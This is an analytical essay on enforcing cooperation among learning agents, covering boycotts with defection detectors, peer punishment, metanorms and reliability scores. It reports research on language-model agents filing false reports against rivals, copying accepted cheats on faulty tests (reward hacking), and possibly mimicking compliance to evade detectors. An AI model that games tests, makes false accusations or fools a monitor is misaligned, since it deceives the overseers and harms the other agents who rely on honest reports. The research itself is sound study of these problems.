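Strategies such as Grim assume that players know what counts as cooperation. In a game that agents learn from experience, cooperating may mean leaving an apple in one place and cleaning a river in another. Lerer and Peysakhovich addressed this in 2018 by having an agent learn a cooperative and a selfish way of playing, then switch between them depending on how the other player behaved.

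In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), the agent learns to predict how the other player will respond to its actions. The paper covers only two-player games, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish. In larger groups, stopping cooperation can punish everyone. Under Grim, if one player in a group of ten cheats, the other nine also lose their share of the fund.

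Retaliation also works only on agents that learn to connect it with their own earlier actions. Opponent-shaping methods try to make use of the other agents' learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes two approaches. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), the best-known version of the first, an agent's updates account for how its actions will change the other agent's policy. In the second, an agent plays many episodes against an opponent that keeps learning, and trains to maximise its reward over all of them. It uses the history within an episode for strategies like tit-for-tat, and the history across episodes to track how its opponent is changing.

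An agent with this ability is stronger in a new sense, because it can teach the others how to treat it. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested such an agent with several ordinary learners in repeated games of three to five players. The ordinary learners updated their policies after each 100-round episode, for 1,000 episodes. These groups generally achieved higher total payoffs than groups of ordinary learners alone.

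The shaping agent often took a large part of the benefit for itself. It exploited its partners in all the three-player games, and did so heavily in the prisoner's dilemma and in Snowdrift, where one player can clear the road for everyone. When it couldn't exploit them, it sometimes accepted a lower reward to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone. Its advantage over ordinary learning shrank as the groups grew.

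In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the group could shape the others. It fell once shapers were a majority, because they overexploited the remaining learners. Souly and colleagues see promise in adding more capable agents to a population that shares a finite resource. But their results also fit the less desirable equilibria that the folk theorem allows, in which the agent best able to influence the others uses that ability mostly for itself.

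### Which strong agents are hard to discipline

Some differences between agents don't affect the power to retaliate. In the prison example from Demir and colleagues, the prisoner with a prior conviction serves five extra years whatever happens. The extra years cancel out of (T − R)/(T − P), so both prisoners need a δ of 0.5. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same number makes no difference either. An agent that earns three times as much per apple is no harder to discipline if its losses are also three times as large.

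A stronger agent is harder to discipline if its strength gives it more to withhold or lets it do well without the others' cooperation. A large endowment does both. An agent that harvests efficiently gets a high return even without a rule, so the threat of dropping the rule can't make it obey a strict cap. But an agent that is more productive when it contributes to the group is easier to discipline, because it gets back much of what it gives.

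The strong agent in Sun and colleagues' apple simulation is productive only at taking apples. The apples it leaves behind earn it nothing unless the others' restraint benefits it in return. If the weak agents threatened to drop the diminishing reward, the threat would therefore deter the strong agent only if it does better with that reward in place than without it. The experiment did not test this. If the strong agent does worse with the diminishing reward in place, the weak agents need some other way to lower its return.

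## Boycotting agents that do not comply

Weak agents that share a map with a strong one can lower its return by taking some of the apples first. Sun and colleagues use this to enforce compliance. Agents that follow the rule identify those that don't, then train on a reward that encourages them to take what a defector would otherwise have taken.

Sun and colleagues assume that nobody has the power to change the environment or impose a fine. They also reject special police agents, because someone would have to deploy them and doing so would take more resources as the population grew.

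### The detector and the boycott ratio

The detector is a program that takes an agent's rewards, actions or both, up to the current time step, and outputs 1 for a defector and 0 for a compliant agent. For a quota, it only needs to check whether the agent has ever taken more than the limit. A rule about training rewards is harder to check because nobody can see directly whether an agent learned from the diminishing reward. The detector has to infer this from the agent's behaviour.

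Sun and colleagues note that the agents could all share one detector, like a city's surveillance cameras, or each have their own, like a conscience. Their experiments use a shared detector.

Compliant agents observe the detector's output and learn from a shaped reward. If Dⱼ(t) is the output for agent j at time t, agent i's shaped reward is

r′ᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − B × [Σⱼ Dⱼ(t) rⱼ(t)] / [Σⱼ Dⱼ(t)].

The fraction is the average reward of the agents the detector has flagged. B is the boycott ratio, and B = 0 means no boycott. When the detector flags nobody, the fraction is 0/0, so the term presumably drops out.

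Suppose there is one defector and B is 1.5. Collecting an apple adds 1 to a compliant agent's shaped reward, and keeping one from the defector adds 1.5. The agent will therefore give up to 1.5 apples to keep one from the defector. With two defectors, averaging over them halves the effect of keeping an apple from either one, so the agent will give up at most 0.75 apples.

This resembles the envy term in inequity aversion, except that envy stops once the other agent is no longer ahead, while the boycott continues no matter how poor the defector becomes.

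The method assumes that most agents already comply (at least 80% in the experiments) and that agents can see how much reward the others collect. Sun and colleagues consider 80% a fairly low bar, since one person in five would be breaking the law in a society at that level. The second assumption is harder to reconcile with their description of agents that decide "in complete isolation of other agents". It is plausible when everyone picks apples from the same map, but less plausible when the agents belong to companies with private accounts.

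### A boycott by the weak harvester

The weak harvester from the earlier example can run the same kind of boycott. If the strong harvester breaks the cap of 3, the weak one chooses its effort y to maximise

y(9 − x − y) − B × x(12 − x − y),

and its best reply becomes y = (9 − x + Bx)/2. A higher B makes it work harder, because each unit of its effort lowers the yield on everything the strong harvester does. The table gives the result when the strong harvester in turn makes its own best reply.

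| Boycott ratio B | Strong effort | Weak effort | Strong return | Weak return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 18.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

The strong harvester earns 18 by keeping to the cap, so it does better by complying at any ratio above about 0.54. It would still prefer no rule, because it would then earn 25.

A mild boycott raises the weak harvester's return, to 4.4 at B = 0.5, because the strong one cuts back. But its return falls quickly at higher ratios, and at B = 2 it earns nothing. The weak harvester also has to exceed the cap to enforce it. If it never worked at more than 3, the strong one could earn 20.25 by defecting, whatever the boycott ratio. The rule would therefore need an exception for boycotters, and the detector would have to recognise that exception.

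In the apple simulations, the boycotters followed the rule themselves, so they could lower a defector's return only by competing for the apples it was likely to go after.

### Equal agents and a quota

Sun and colleagues first tested the boycott on five equally capable agents, using the same 20 × 20 grid as in the simulation with a strong agent. No agent was supposed to collect more than three apples at a time. A tree died if agents took more than five apples from it, and a new one appeared at a random location. Four agents complied, and the fifth took up to five apples at a time. When all five complied instead, they averaged 984.7 apples each.

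| Boycott ratio B | Each compliant agent | Defector | Defector's gain over complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | +78.6 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | +29.2 |
| 1.0 | 949.5 | **891.7** | −93.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | −113.0 |
| 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | −166.7 |

At B = 1, the defector collects 9% less than it would by complying, so the compliance condition now holds. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives a break-even ratio of about 0.6.

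Both the defector and the compliant agents collect fewer apples at B = 1 than at B = 0. The defector's return falls by 171.6 and each compliant agent's by 26.5, a total of about 278 apples across the five agents. Agents that go out of their way to compete for the same apples presumably waste time they could have spent gathering elsewhere.

The boycott also hurts the compliant agents more than the defection does. Each of them loses 8.7 apples to the defection and a further three times that amount to the boycott. The boycott makes sense as a threat that seldom has to be carried out, but some agents must be willing to carry it out.

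### A stronger defector

A boycott is harder to make effective when the defector is also the strongest agent. In the simulation with the diminishing reward, the strong agent collected 887.2 apples by complying and 1,110.0 by defecting without a boycott.

| Boycott ratio B | Each compliant agent | Strong defector | Defector's gain over complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 791.2 | 1,045.0 | +157.8 |
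| 1.0 | 777.8 | 969.0 | +81.8 |
| 1.5 | 762.2 | **869.6** | −17.6 |
| 2.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 | −27.6 |

A ratio of 1, which easily deterred the equal defector, still leaves the strong one with 9% more than it would get by complying. The break-even ratio is about 1.4. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the defector's strength. The figures fit this explanation, since the strong agent has nearly three times as much to gain by defecting and, at B = 1, loses only 141.0 apples to the boycott, against 171.6 for the equal defector. But the two experiments also enforce different rules, so strength may not be the whole explanation.

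At B = 1.5, the strong agent collects 17.6 fewer apples by defecting than by complying, a loss of 2%. Raising the ratio to 2 barely helps, since the strong agent loses another 10.0 apples while each compliant agent loses 59.1. Even then, the defector collects more than the agents boycotting it.

It is hard to know how far to trust a margin of 2%, because Sun and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. Each figure is an average over 100 episodes after training, but agents that start from different random settings can learn quite different habits. In the quota experiment, the compliant agents lost 0.9 apples each when B rose from 1 to 1.5 and 38.7 each when it rose from 1.5 to 2, and some of that unevenness may be chance. The deterrent effect on equal agents is probably too large for such variation to explain, but I would not say the same of the strong agent's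 17.6 apples.

Sun and colleagues also warn that a higher ratio isn't always better, because the lower returns may drive agents out of the compliant group. They compare this to raising a tax rate, which collects more from those who pay but may also lead more people to evade. They leave this question to future research.

### When two agents may defect

The third experiment has ten equally capable agents, eight of which always keep to the limit of three apples. Sun and colleagues trained the agents separately for each combination of choices by the other two. The first number in each cell is the return of the agent choosing the row.

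Without a boycott:

| | Other complies | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 728.1, 728.1 | 677.4, 935.0 |
| **Defect** | 935.0, 677.4 | 844.2, 844.2 |

With a boycott at B = 2 (when both comply there is nobody to boycott, so that cell stays the same):

| | Other complies | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 728.1, 728.1 | 683.1, 481.0 |
| **Defect** | 481.0, 683.1 | 677.8, 677.8 |

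With the boycott, each of the two agents does better by complying than by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual compliance replaces mutual defection as the Nash equilibrium, and it now gives each agent a higher reward than mutual defection does. Both would still prefer the 844.2 they could get by defecting if there were no boycotts.

An agent has much more reason to comply when the other agent also complies. Defecting then loses it 247.1 apples, compared with only 5.3 (less than 1%) when the other defects. If another training run reversed that small difference, mutual defection would also be an equilibrium. The two agents would then be in something like a stag hunt, where each does best to comply only if it is fairly sure the other will.

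A second defector makes the boycott much weaker. The boycott takes 454 apples from a lone defector but only 166.4 from each of two. This is partly because there is one fewer boycotter, and partly because the formula averages the defectors' rewards, which halves the reward for taking an apple from either one. Summing the rewards would remove this dilution, but the compliant agents would probably also lose more by boycotting.

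With two defectors among ten agents, the population is already at the 80% limit, and the ratio is the highest in any of the experiments. A lower ratio might well fail here. These results don't show what happens with three defectors, and Sun and colleagues list the minimum share of compliant agents among their open questions.

However, a large compliant group is effective against a single defector. At the same ratio of 2, a boycott by nine agents cut the lone defector's return by 49%, compared with 23% for the boycott by four agents in the smaller quota experiment.

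Since all ten agents are equally capable, the figures should apply to any one that might defect. Universal compliance is then an equilibrium, at least when the only alternative is to take up to five apples at a time. But the experiment keeps eight agents compliant by design, so it cannot show that a population would reach that equilibrium by itself. There is also no corresponding matrix for unequal agents, so the evidence that a boycott can make a strong agent follow a rule that lowers its return is limited to the two rows of the earlier table where the gain from defecting turns negative.

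### How accurate the detector has to be

A simple check could always tell whether an agent had followed the quota. For the diminishing reward, Sun and colleagues used 10,000 recorded episodes, half from agents that followed the rule and half from agents that didn't. They converted each episode into a sequence of rewards, trained a four-layer neural network on a random four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. The network identified defectors with high accuracy, and did better with longer sequences.

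A detector that needs a long sequence gives a defector time to profit before the boycott begins. The strong agent in particular can't be allowed much of this. Suppose the boycott's effect is proportional to the share of time p during which the detector flags the defector. At B = 1.5, the full boycott costs the strong agent 1,110.0 − 869.6 = 240.4 apples, and its gain from defecting is 222.8. The boycott therefore deters it only if

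240.4 × p ≥ 222.8, that is, if p ≥ 0.93.

For the equal defector at B = 1, the same calculation gives 0.46, so a detector that misses half of that agent's defection would still be good enough.

False alarms make the requirement stricter. If the detector also flags the strong agent for a share q of the time it complies, and being flagged lowers its reward by as much as before, the condition becomes p − q ≥ 0.93. The rates of missed defections and false alarms can then add up to at most about 7%.

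The network may be especially likely to mistake compliant strong agents for disobedient ones. Sun and colleagues do not say whether the compliant half of their recordings included strong agents. If it consisted mostly of weak ones, the network could have learned to recognise fast gathering rather than disobedience. A strong agent that expects to be boycotted even if it complies has no reason to comply.

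A false alarm also interferes with the shaped reward. If the detector flags an innocent agent along with the real defector, the average again halves the weight on the defector. Read literally, the formula also includes a flagged agent's own reward in the average. With B = 1, an innocent agent flagged alone would therefore get a shaped reward of zero however many apples it collected, and at a higher ratio it would learn to avoid apples.

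The balance of the test set matters too, because half of its recordings came from defectors, whereas at least four-fifths of the agents in the games comply. In a population of 100 agents with 20 defectors, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of agent would flag 19 defectors and 4 innocent agents. If only one of the 100 defected, it would still flag about five of the other 99, so most of the agents it flagged would be innocent. The more the boycott deters defection, the larger the share of boycotted agents that are innocent.

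Agents also keep learning after the detector's training ends. A strong agent could take slightly less, or vary its pace, until its rewards look like those of a compliant agent. That might not be a serious problem, since an agent that always has to imitate compliance is close to complying. Sun and colleagues leave open what effect detection errors have and how to keep training a detector while the agents adapt.

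### Peer punishment in later research

No later work seems to have built directly on the boycott formula. Sun and colleagues' 2019 conference paper describes the method but leaves out the experimental results, which appear only in the longer manuscript. But several later projects address the same difficulties in other ways.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these in design. It too combines a component that detects defection with punishment by other agents. Its detector also estimates how serious the defection is, and it learns from the game's rewards instead of from labelled recordings. The agents vary the probability that they will punish, whereas Sun's boycotters apply a constant ratio. This substantially reduced costly punishment that achieved nothing, while cooperation increased. Such flexibility might help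 with the strong agent, where raising the ratio from 1.5 to 2 hurt mainly the boycotters.

Agents can also learn what to punish without a shared detector. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), each agent learns its own classifier, which predicts whether the rest of the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The agent receives an extra reward for disapproving when the classifier predicts that others would, and a penalty for getting this wrong. A designer doesn't have to define defection in advance, but the agents enforce whatever the group happens to punish, which may not protect weak agents.

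If agents supply the evidence themselves, they may lie. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report one another for breaking rules, and at first removed every reported agent. Half of the agents in each group were badly behaved. In simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbot services, false reports got good agents removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the third simulation, a shared fishery, badly behaved agents reported mostly real violations when they had not been told to compete aggressively. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this is because overfishing hurts the other agents, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offender. This is mildly encouraging for boycotts over a shared resource.

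It is less clear whether language models would run a boycott sensibly. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models played a game in which each participant decides how much to put into a common pot and can then punish others. The option to punish raises people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32. Several models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, tended to punish the agents that contributed most. A boycott aimed at the most generous agents would be worse than none, though these models are small by current standards and larger ones may do better.

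In some settings retaliation is a bad idea even if every agent targets the right offender. Cheang, Brandão and Sichman, in *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that overtakes recklessly to save a few seconds. Other cars could hardly punish it without endangering passengers. In a closely connected system, a minor violation could also make every agent retaliate at once, far out of proportion to the harm. Cheang and colleagues propose a central regulator that learns to set a limit and a fine. In their simulation, five selfish agents used up a shared resource early in each episode without the regulator, but learned to harvest close to the sustainable maximum when it was present. Under this approach the agents no longer do the enforcing themselves, and the outcome depends on the regulator's designer having good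 incentives.

Agents can also use retaliation to protect agreements that harm everyone else, as the members of a cartel do. To prevent this, *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a shaped reward that penalises an agent for acting differently after a rival breaks the agreement than after the rival cooperates. A boycott is exactly this difference in behaviour, so a designer who used the penalty to stop price-fixing would also stop agents from boycotting a strong agent that takes too many apples.

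## Who pays for enforcement, and how it is abused

An agent that boycotts a defector gives up apples of its own, while every compliant agent benefits if the defector gives in. Each compliant agent would therefore like the others to do the boycotting, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. Enforcement is a public good because it benefits everyone in the group, including those who did not contribute to it. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) makes this point about incentive systems in general, saying that they take resources to provide, so some members will freeload on them. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) adds that a punisher also risks retaliation.

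This problem doesn't appear in the two-harvester example because the weak harvester is the only possible enforcer. With two weak harvesters, each could leave the extra work to the other.

### A compliant agent that does not boycott

Sun and colleagues let their agents either break the rule or follow it and boycott whoever breaks it. No agent can follow the rule and leave the boycott to others. They say that compliant agents are "highly motivated to comply" because complying lets them help lower a defector's reward. But an agent has that motive only if it already trains on the boycott reward, and its owner may care only about apples.

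The missing test would be easy to run. In the quota game, three of the four compliant agents could boycott the defector while the fourth followed the quota but did not boycott (a boycott ratio of 0). If the fourth agent collected more apples than each of the other three, every agent's owner would have a reason to drop the boycott. The test would also show whether three boycotters are enough to deter the defector.

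If each boycotter does an equal share of the damage, the published results give a rough estimate of how many are needed. In the quota game at a ratio of 1, each of the four boycotters deprives the defector of about 43 apples, and the defector gains 78.6 by breaking the rule. Two boycotters would be enough, so the boycott would still work if the other two stopped. Against the strong agent at a ratio of 1.5, each boycotter takes away about 60 apples, and the strong agent gains 222.8 by defecting, so the boycott fails if any of the four stops.

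An owner might keep boycotting if everything depended on it, but the weak agents gain hardly anything when the boycott succeeds. They average 796.2 apples if the strong agent complies, 795.5 if it defects and nobody boycotts it, and 762.2 if it defects and they do. Suppose their owners decide together whether to commit to the boycott, and the strong agent defects anyway with probability p. Committing is worthwhile only if

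(1 − p) × 796.2 + p × 762.2 ≥ 795.5, that is, if p ≤ 0.02.

The owners would need to be 98% sure that the threat would work. In the quota game at a ratio of 1, where defection hurts the others more, they would need to be only 75% sure.

Enforcement can also weaken when everyone complies, because agents that would boycott a defector then earn exactly as much as agents that would not. Owners could remove their agents' willingness to boycott, and no one would notice until a defector appeared.

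### Punishing those who do not punish

Sun and colleagues describe the boycott as "a new regulation". On that reading, an agent that refuses to boycott is also breaking a rule, and the others could boycott it too. *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986) calls this kind of second-level rule a metanorm.

*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) describes Axelrod's simulation of 20 agents. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Agents differ in boldness, which determines how much risk of being seen they will accept, and in vengefulness, the probability that they punish a defection they have seen. After every four rounds, the highest-scoring agents are copied twice and the lowest-scoring ones disappear. Since punishers lose 2 points, agents that leave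 punishment to others score higher. Vengefulness declines, boldness rises and the norm against defecting collapses.

With the metanorm, an agent that sees a defection and lets it pass can itself lose 9 to anyone who notices. Suppose each of the 18 other agents has an even chance of noticing, and punishes one time in seven when it does. Letting the defection pass saves 2 and brings an expected loss of

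18 × 1/2 × 1/7 × 9 ≈ 11.6.

Even a little vengefulness therefore makes it worthwhile to punish defectors. But punishing the non-punishers also costs 2, so the same problem returns at the next level. Axelrod avoids this by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment, so no agent can punish defectors while sparing those who let them off. (Whether the model needs this assumption is disputed.)

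Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's metanorms simulation for much longer than was practical in 1986. With his original parameters, metanorms fail to prevent defection most of the time in the long run, whatever the starting conditions. Slightly different parameters, or changes to some arbitrary assumptions, can also reverse the original results.

A metanorm would be harder still to apply to the apple boycott. The detector would have to detect a failure to boycott, which may look the same as gathering apples somewhere else. Flagging a non-boycotter would also halve the pressure on the defector, just as a false alarm does.

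### Punishment can protect any rule

If a group punishes everyone who breaks a rule, and everyone who fails to punish, each member does best to follow the rule, whatever the rule is. Boyd and Richerson made this argument in 1992, and the review article *Punishment* summarises it as showing that punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group. Suppose a rule requires each agent to throw away five apples, and the group takes ten from any agent that refuses. Every agent will then throw away five apples, although nobody benefits.

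The same reasoning applies to a rule that weak agents must leave the best trees to the strong ones. Strong agents may even be better able to enforce it. A rule can therefore be self-enforcing without being good for the group.

Learning agents can pick up pointless rules too, and these can even help them. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trained agents to forage where some berries were poisonous. The poison acted with a delay, so the agents struggled to learn which berries caused it. They did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped them learn to punish and comply faster and more stably, and improved outcomes in the middle stages of learning. Köster and a larger team published further work on the effect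 in 2022.

Agents can learn to enforce rules, but their owners still need a reason to let them. In the 2021 work on public sanctions, a bonus for disapproval removes the second-order problem during training. But this bonus is also a shaped reward, so an owner can decline it.

### People who punish at a loss

People often enforce rules without such a bonus. Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) is a standard reference for this. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* reports that people will pay to punish defectors even in anonymous, one-off encounters, which helps sustain cooperation. It adds that this is puzzling because natural selection should favour those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others.

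*Punishment* offers two possible explanations. People who see someone punish a defector may cooperate more with the punisher later. Or human psychology may have developed in conditions where encounters were rarely anonymous or one-off, so people in laboratories follow habits that usually benefit them elsewhere. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the same behavior from an agent trained only to collect apples for itself.

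Even among people, effective punishment may take time to develop. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025), groups of ten students played an anonymous public-goods game for ten rounds. Each group passed written advice to the next group, or some of its members stayed on. Coordinated punishment developed over successive groups, and its effectiveness depended on how many people joined in.

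*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) points out that even when every cooperator is willing to punish, punishment is likely to fail if the punishers lose more than the fines they impose. The apple boycott crosses this line as the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2. At 1.5, the four weak agents together lose about 133 apples to take 240 from the strong one. At 2, they lose about 370 to take 250.

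In an experiment with repeated games, people who did not punish earned more than those who did. *When Punishment Pays* replies that the experiment used pairs, where a player can retaliate by no longer cooperating. In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation would hurt everyone, as the Grim strategy does, so a punishment aimed at one member is more useful.

People sometimes punish the wrong group member. Defectors who have been punished may retaliate against the cooperators who punished them. According to *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), this retaliation has its own second-order free-rider problem, since some defectors leave it to others. That can make punishing defectors effective again.

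### Language models that can pay to punish

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the human habit of punishing others even when it leaves the punisher worse off. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of seven agents over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common project. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally.

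Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member could pay one token to give another member one token or to take three away. Each agent received a further 20 tokens per round for these payments and kept what it did not spend. If nobody used sanctions, each agent earned 52 tokens when all contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

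Suppose all seven agents choose sanctions and one contributes nothing. It gains about 15.4 tokens by free riding, so the others must spend six tokens between them, which takes 18 from it, to make free riding unprofitable. If the free rider then starts to contribute, each of the others gains about 4.6 tokens per round. An agent that paid all six tokens alone would recover them within two rounds, but the other five would receive the same benefit without paying. The game resembles Chicken because each agent would rather pay than let the free riding continue, but would most like someone else to pay.

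The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much each agent lost to punishment per round, based on comparing the average payoff with what the contributions alone should have produced. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment token destroys four (one from the punisher and three from the target).

| | Contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff | Lost to punishment |
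|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | **48.1** | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | **10.6** |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
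| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, and all of them contributed less than the four ordinary models. o1-mini mostly chose to play without sanctions and wrote that contributing nothing was then its best option. But o3-mini at medium effort chose sanctions every time and still contributed only about half its tokens, so avoiding enforcement cannot fully explain the low contributions.

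People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Favoring rewards probably helped the models' payoffs. With o3-mini at high effort, cooperation produced about 7.5 tokens per agent and punishment destroyed 10.6, leaving the agents worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. The results for this model and o1-preview each come from a single run. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

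*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight arrangements in a simulated market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents, told to care only about their own gains, traded goods and could cheat by not delivering. When agents could pay 1 to take 3 from another agent, honest agents gained an average of 685 over 200 rounds, the lowest of the eight results, compared with 1,209 when there was no formal mechanism.

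Ng and Shen attribute this to agents free-riding on one another's sanctions. But if nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as the one without sanctions. It was already 41% behind in the first 50 rounds, before Ng and Shen added agents programmed to cheat. Perhaps the agents did punish and gained little from it, or the option distracted them from trading. Chance may also have contributed, since each arrangement was run only once. The best result, 1,556, came from having a neutral program carry out trades for both sides. Neither side could then cheat, so nobody had to pay for punishment.

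Punishment can also work when agents use it only briefly, as a boycott is supposed to. In one run reported in *Bias Cascade* (2026), contributions without punishment fell from 46% of the agents' resources to nothing over five rounds. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, although the agents punished only at the start. The small models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* did not respond to punishment this way, and they also showed almost no tendency to retaliate when punished.

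### False reports and reliability scores

Enforcement would take agents much less effort if they only had to report a violation and someone else imposed the penalty. Ye and Steinhardt tested such a system in the three simulations described in the previous section. In two of them, false reports removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones, so easy reporting evidently also made it easy to attack a competitor.

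The agents filed false reports without being taught to. In one set of tests, the bad agents were models that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on harmful advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting. In another, prompts told the agents to win at all costs. These agents filed so many false reports that most agents in the fishery were gone within three rounds.

To catch false accusations, Ye and Steinhardt used a small language model to check each report. This helped, but false accusers could keep trying without penalty. Removing any agent whose report failed the check stopped the repeated attempts, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake. In one chatbot test, this rule did worse than removing agents at random.

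Their most consistent solution gives each agent a reliability score. If the checks have confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f, its score is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. One false report lowers its score to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6, but the agent stays in the system. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused agent, and the platform investigates when the total reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger an investigation, but one from a repeated false accuser is not. The platform removes the accused agent only if the investigation confirms a violation.

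The penalty grows with each false report. An agent needs six confirmed reports to regain a score of 2/3 after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. If false and confirmed reports carried equal weight, an agent could file 100 false reports out of 300 and still have a score of 2/3, but the growing penalty limits it to nine.

The table gives the results for the fine-tuned agents. A value of 1 means that a system did no better than removing agents at random, and higher values mean that it removed more bad agents while removing the same share of good ones.

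| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Reliability score, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | **7.65** |
| Reliability score, growing penalty | **2.76** | **2.39** | 4.47 |

Some of the improvement comes from checking alone. The growing penalty helped further in all three simulations, although equal weights did better in the fishery. The score with the growing penalty ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Ye and Steinhardt report that, when both systems removed the same share of bad agents, their best system wrongly removed half as many good agents as their simplest one.

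But this system needs an outside authority, the platform, to pay for the checks and carry out the removals, and the apple game has none. Agents can also still leave the reporting to others. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that many violations may go unreported, and suggest requiring agents to review one another or paying a small bonus for accurate reports. Their mathematical analysis is limited to one reporter at a time, so it does not cover groups that coordinate their accusations.

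Such a system may also make a strong agent's owner less willing to accept a rule. Where agents compete for customers, the most successful one is presumably the most tempting target for a false report, and removal is permanent. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* calls for proportional, reversible sanctions, which would at least limit the owner's loss from a mistaken one.

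### When defection spreads

Sun and colleagues, like Ye and Steinhardt, fix the share of well-behaved agents at the start. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that compliance can fall quickly when agents see one another's work. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were told not to cheat the test and to report any task they could not complete.

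Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. The share was 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that an automatic check had accepted the result, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. These results are a bad sign for boycotts, which are also meant to deter others by making an example of the defector.

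Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One agent always cheated and 64 always behaved honestly. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the agents that were free to choose rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. That left compliance in this group at 70%, below the 80% that Sun and colleagues assume.

These agents had different reasons to defect than the agents in the apple game. Cheating took nothing from their teammates, and they could see in the record how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. How often agents cheated also varied by model and task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, where the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that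 had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record.

Warnings from honest agents helped, and sending them was almost no burden, so agents have little reason to leave them to others. One message in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. But warnings had to come early, before the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed that the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% if it did not show whether it had been.

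Other agents can see a strong agent ignore the diminishing reward and succeed until the detector flags it. If other strong agents copy it before then, the boycott will begin with more defectors and fewer agents to punish them.

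## Payments and reward-sharing contracts

Boycotts and punishments make defection less profitable. Those who gain from a constraint could instead pay the strong agent to accept it, but only if they gain enough to cover the agent's loss.

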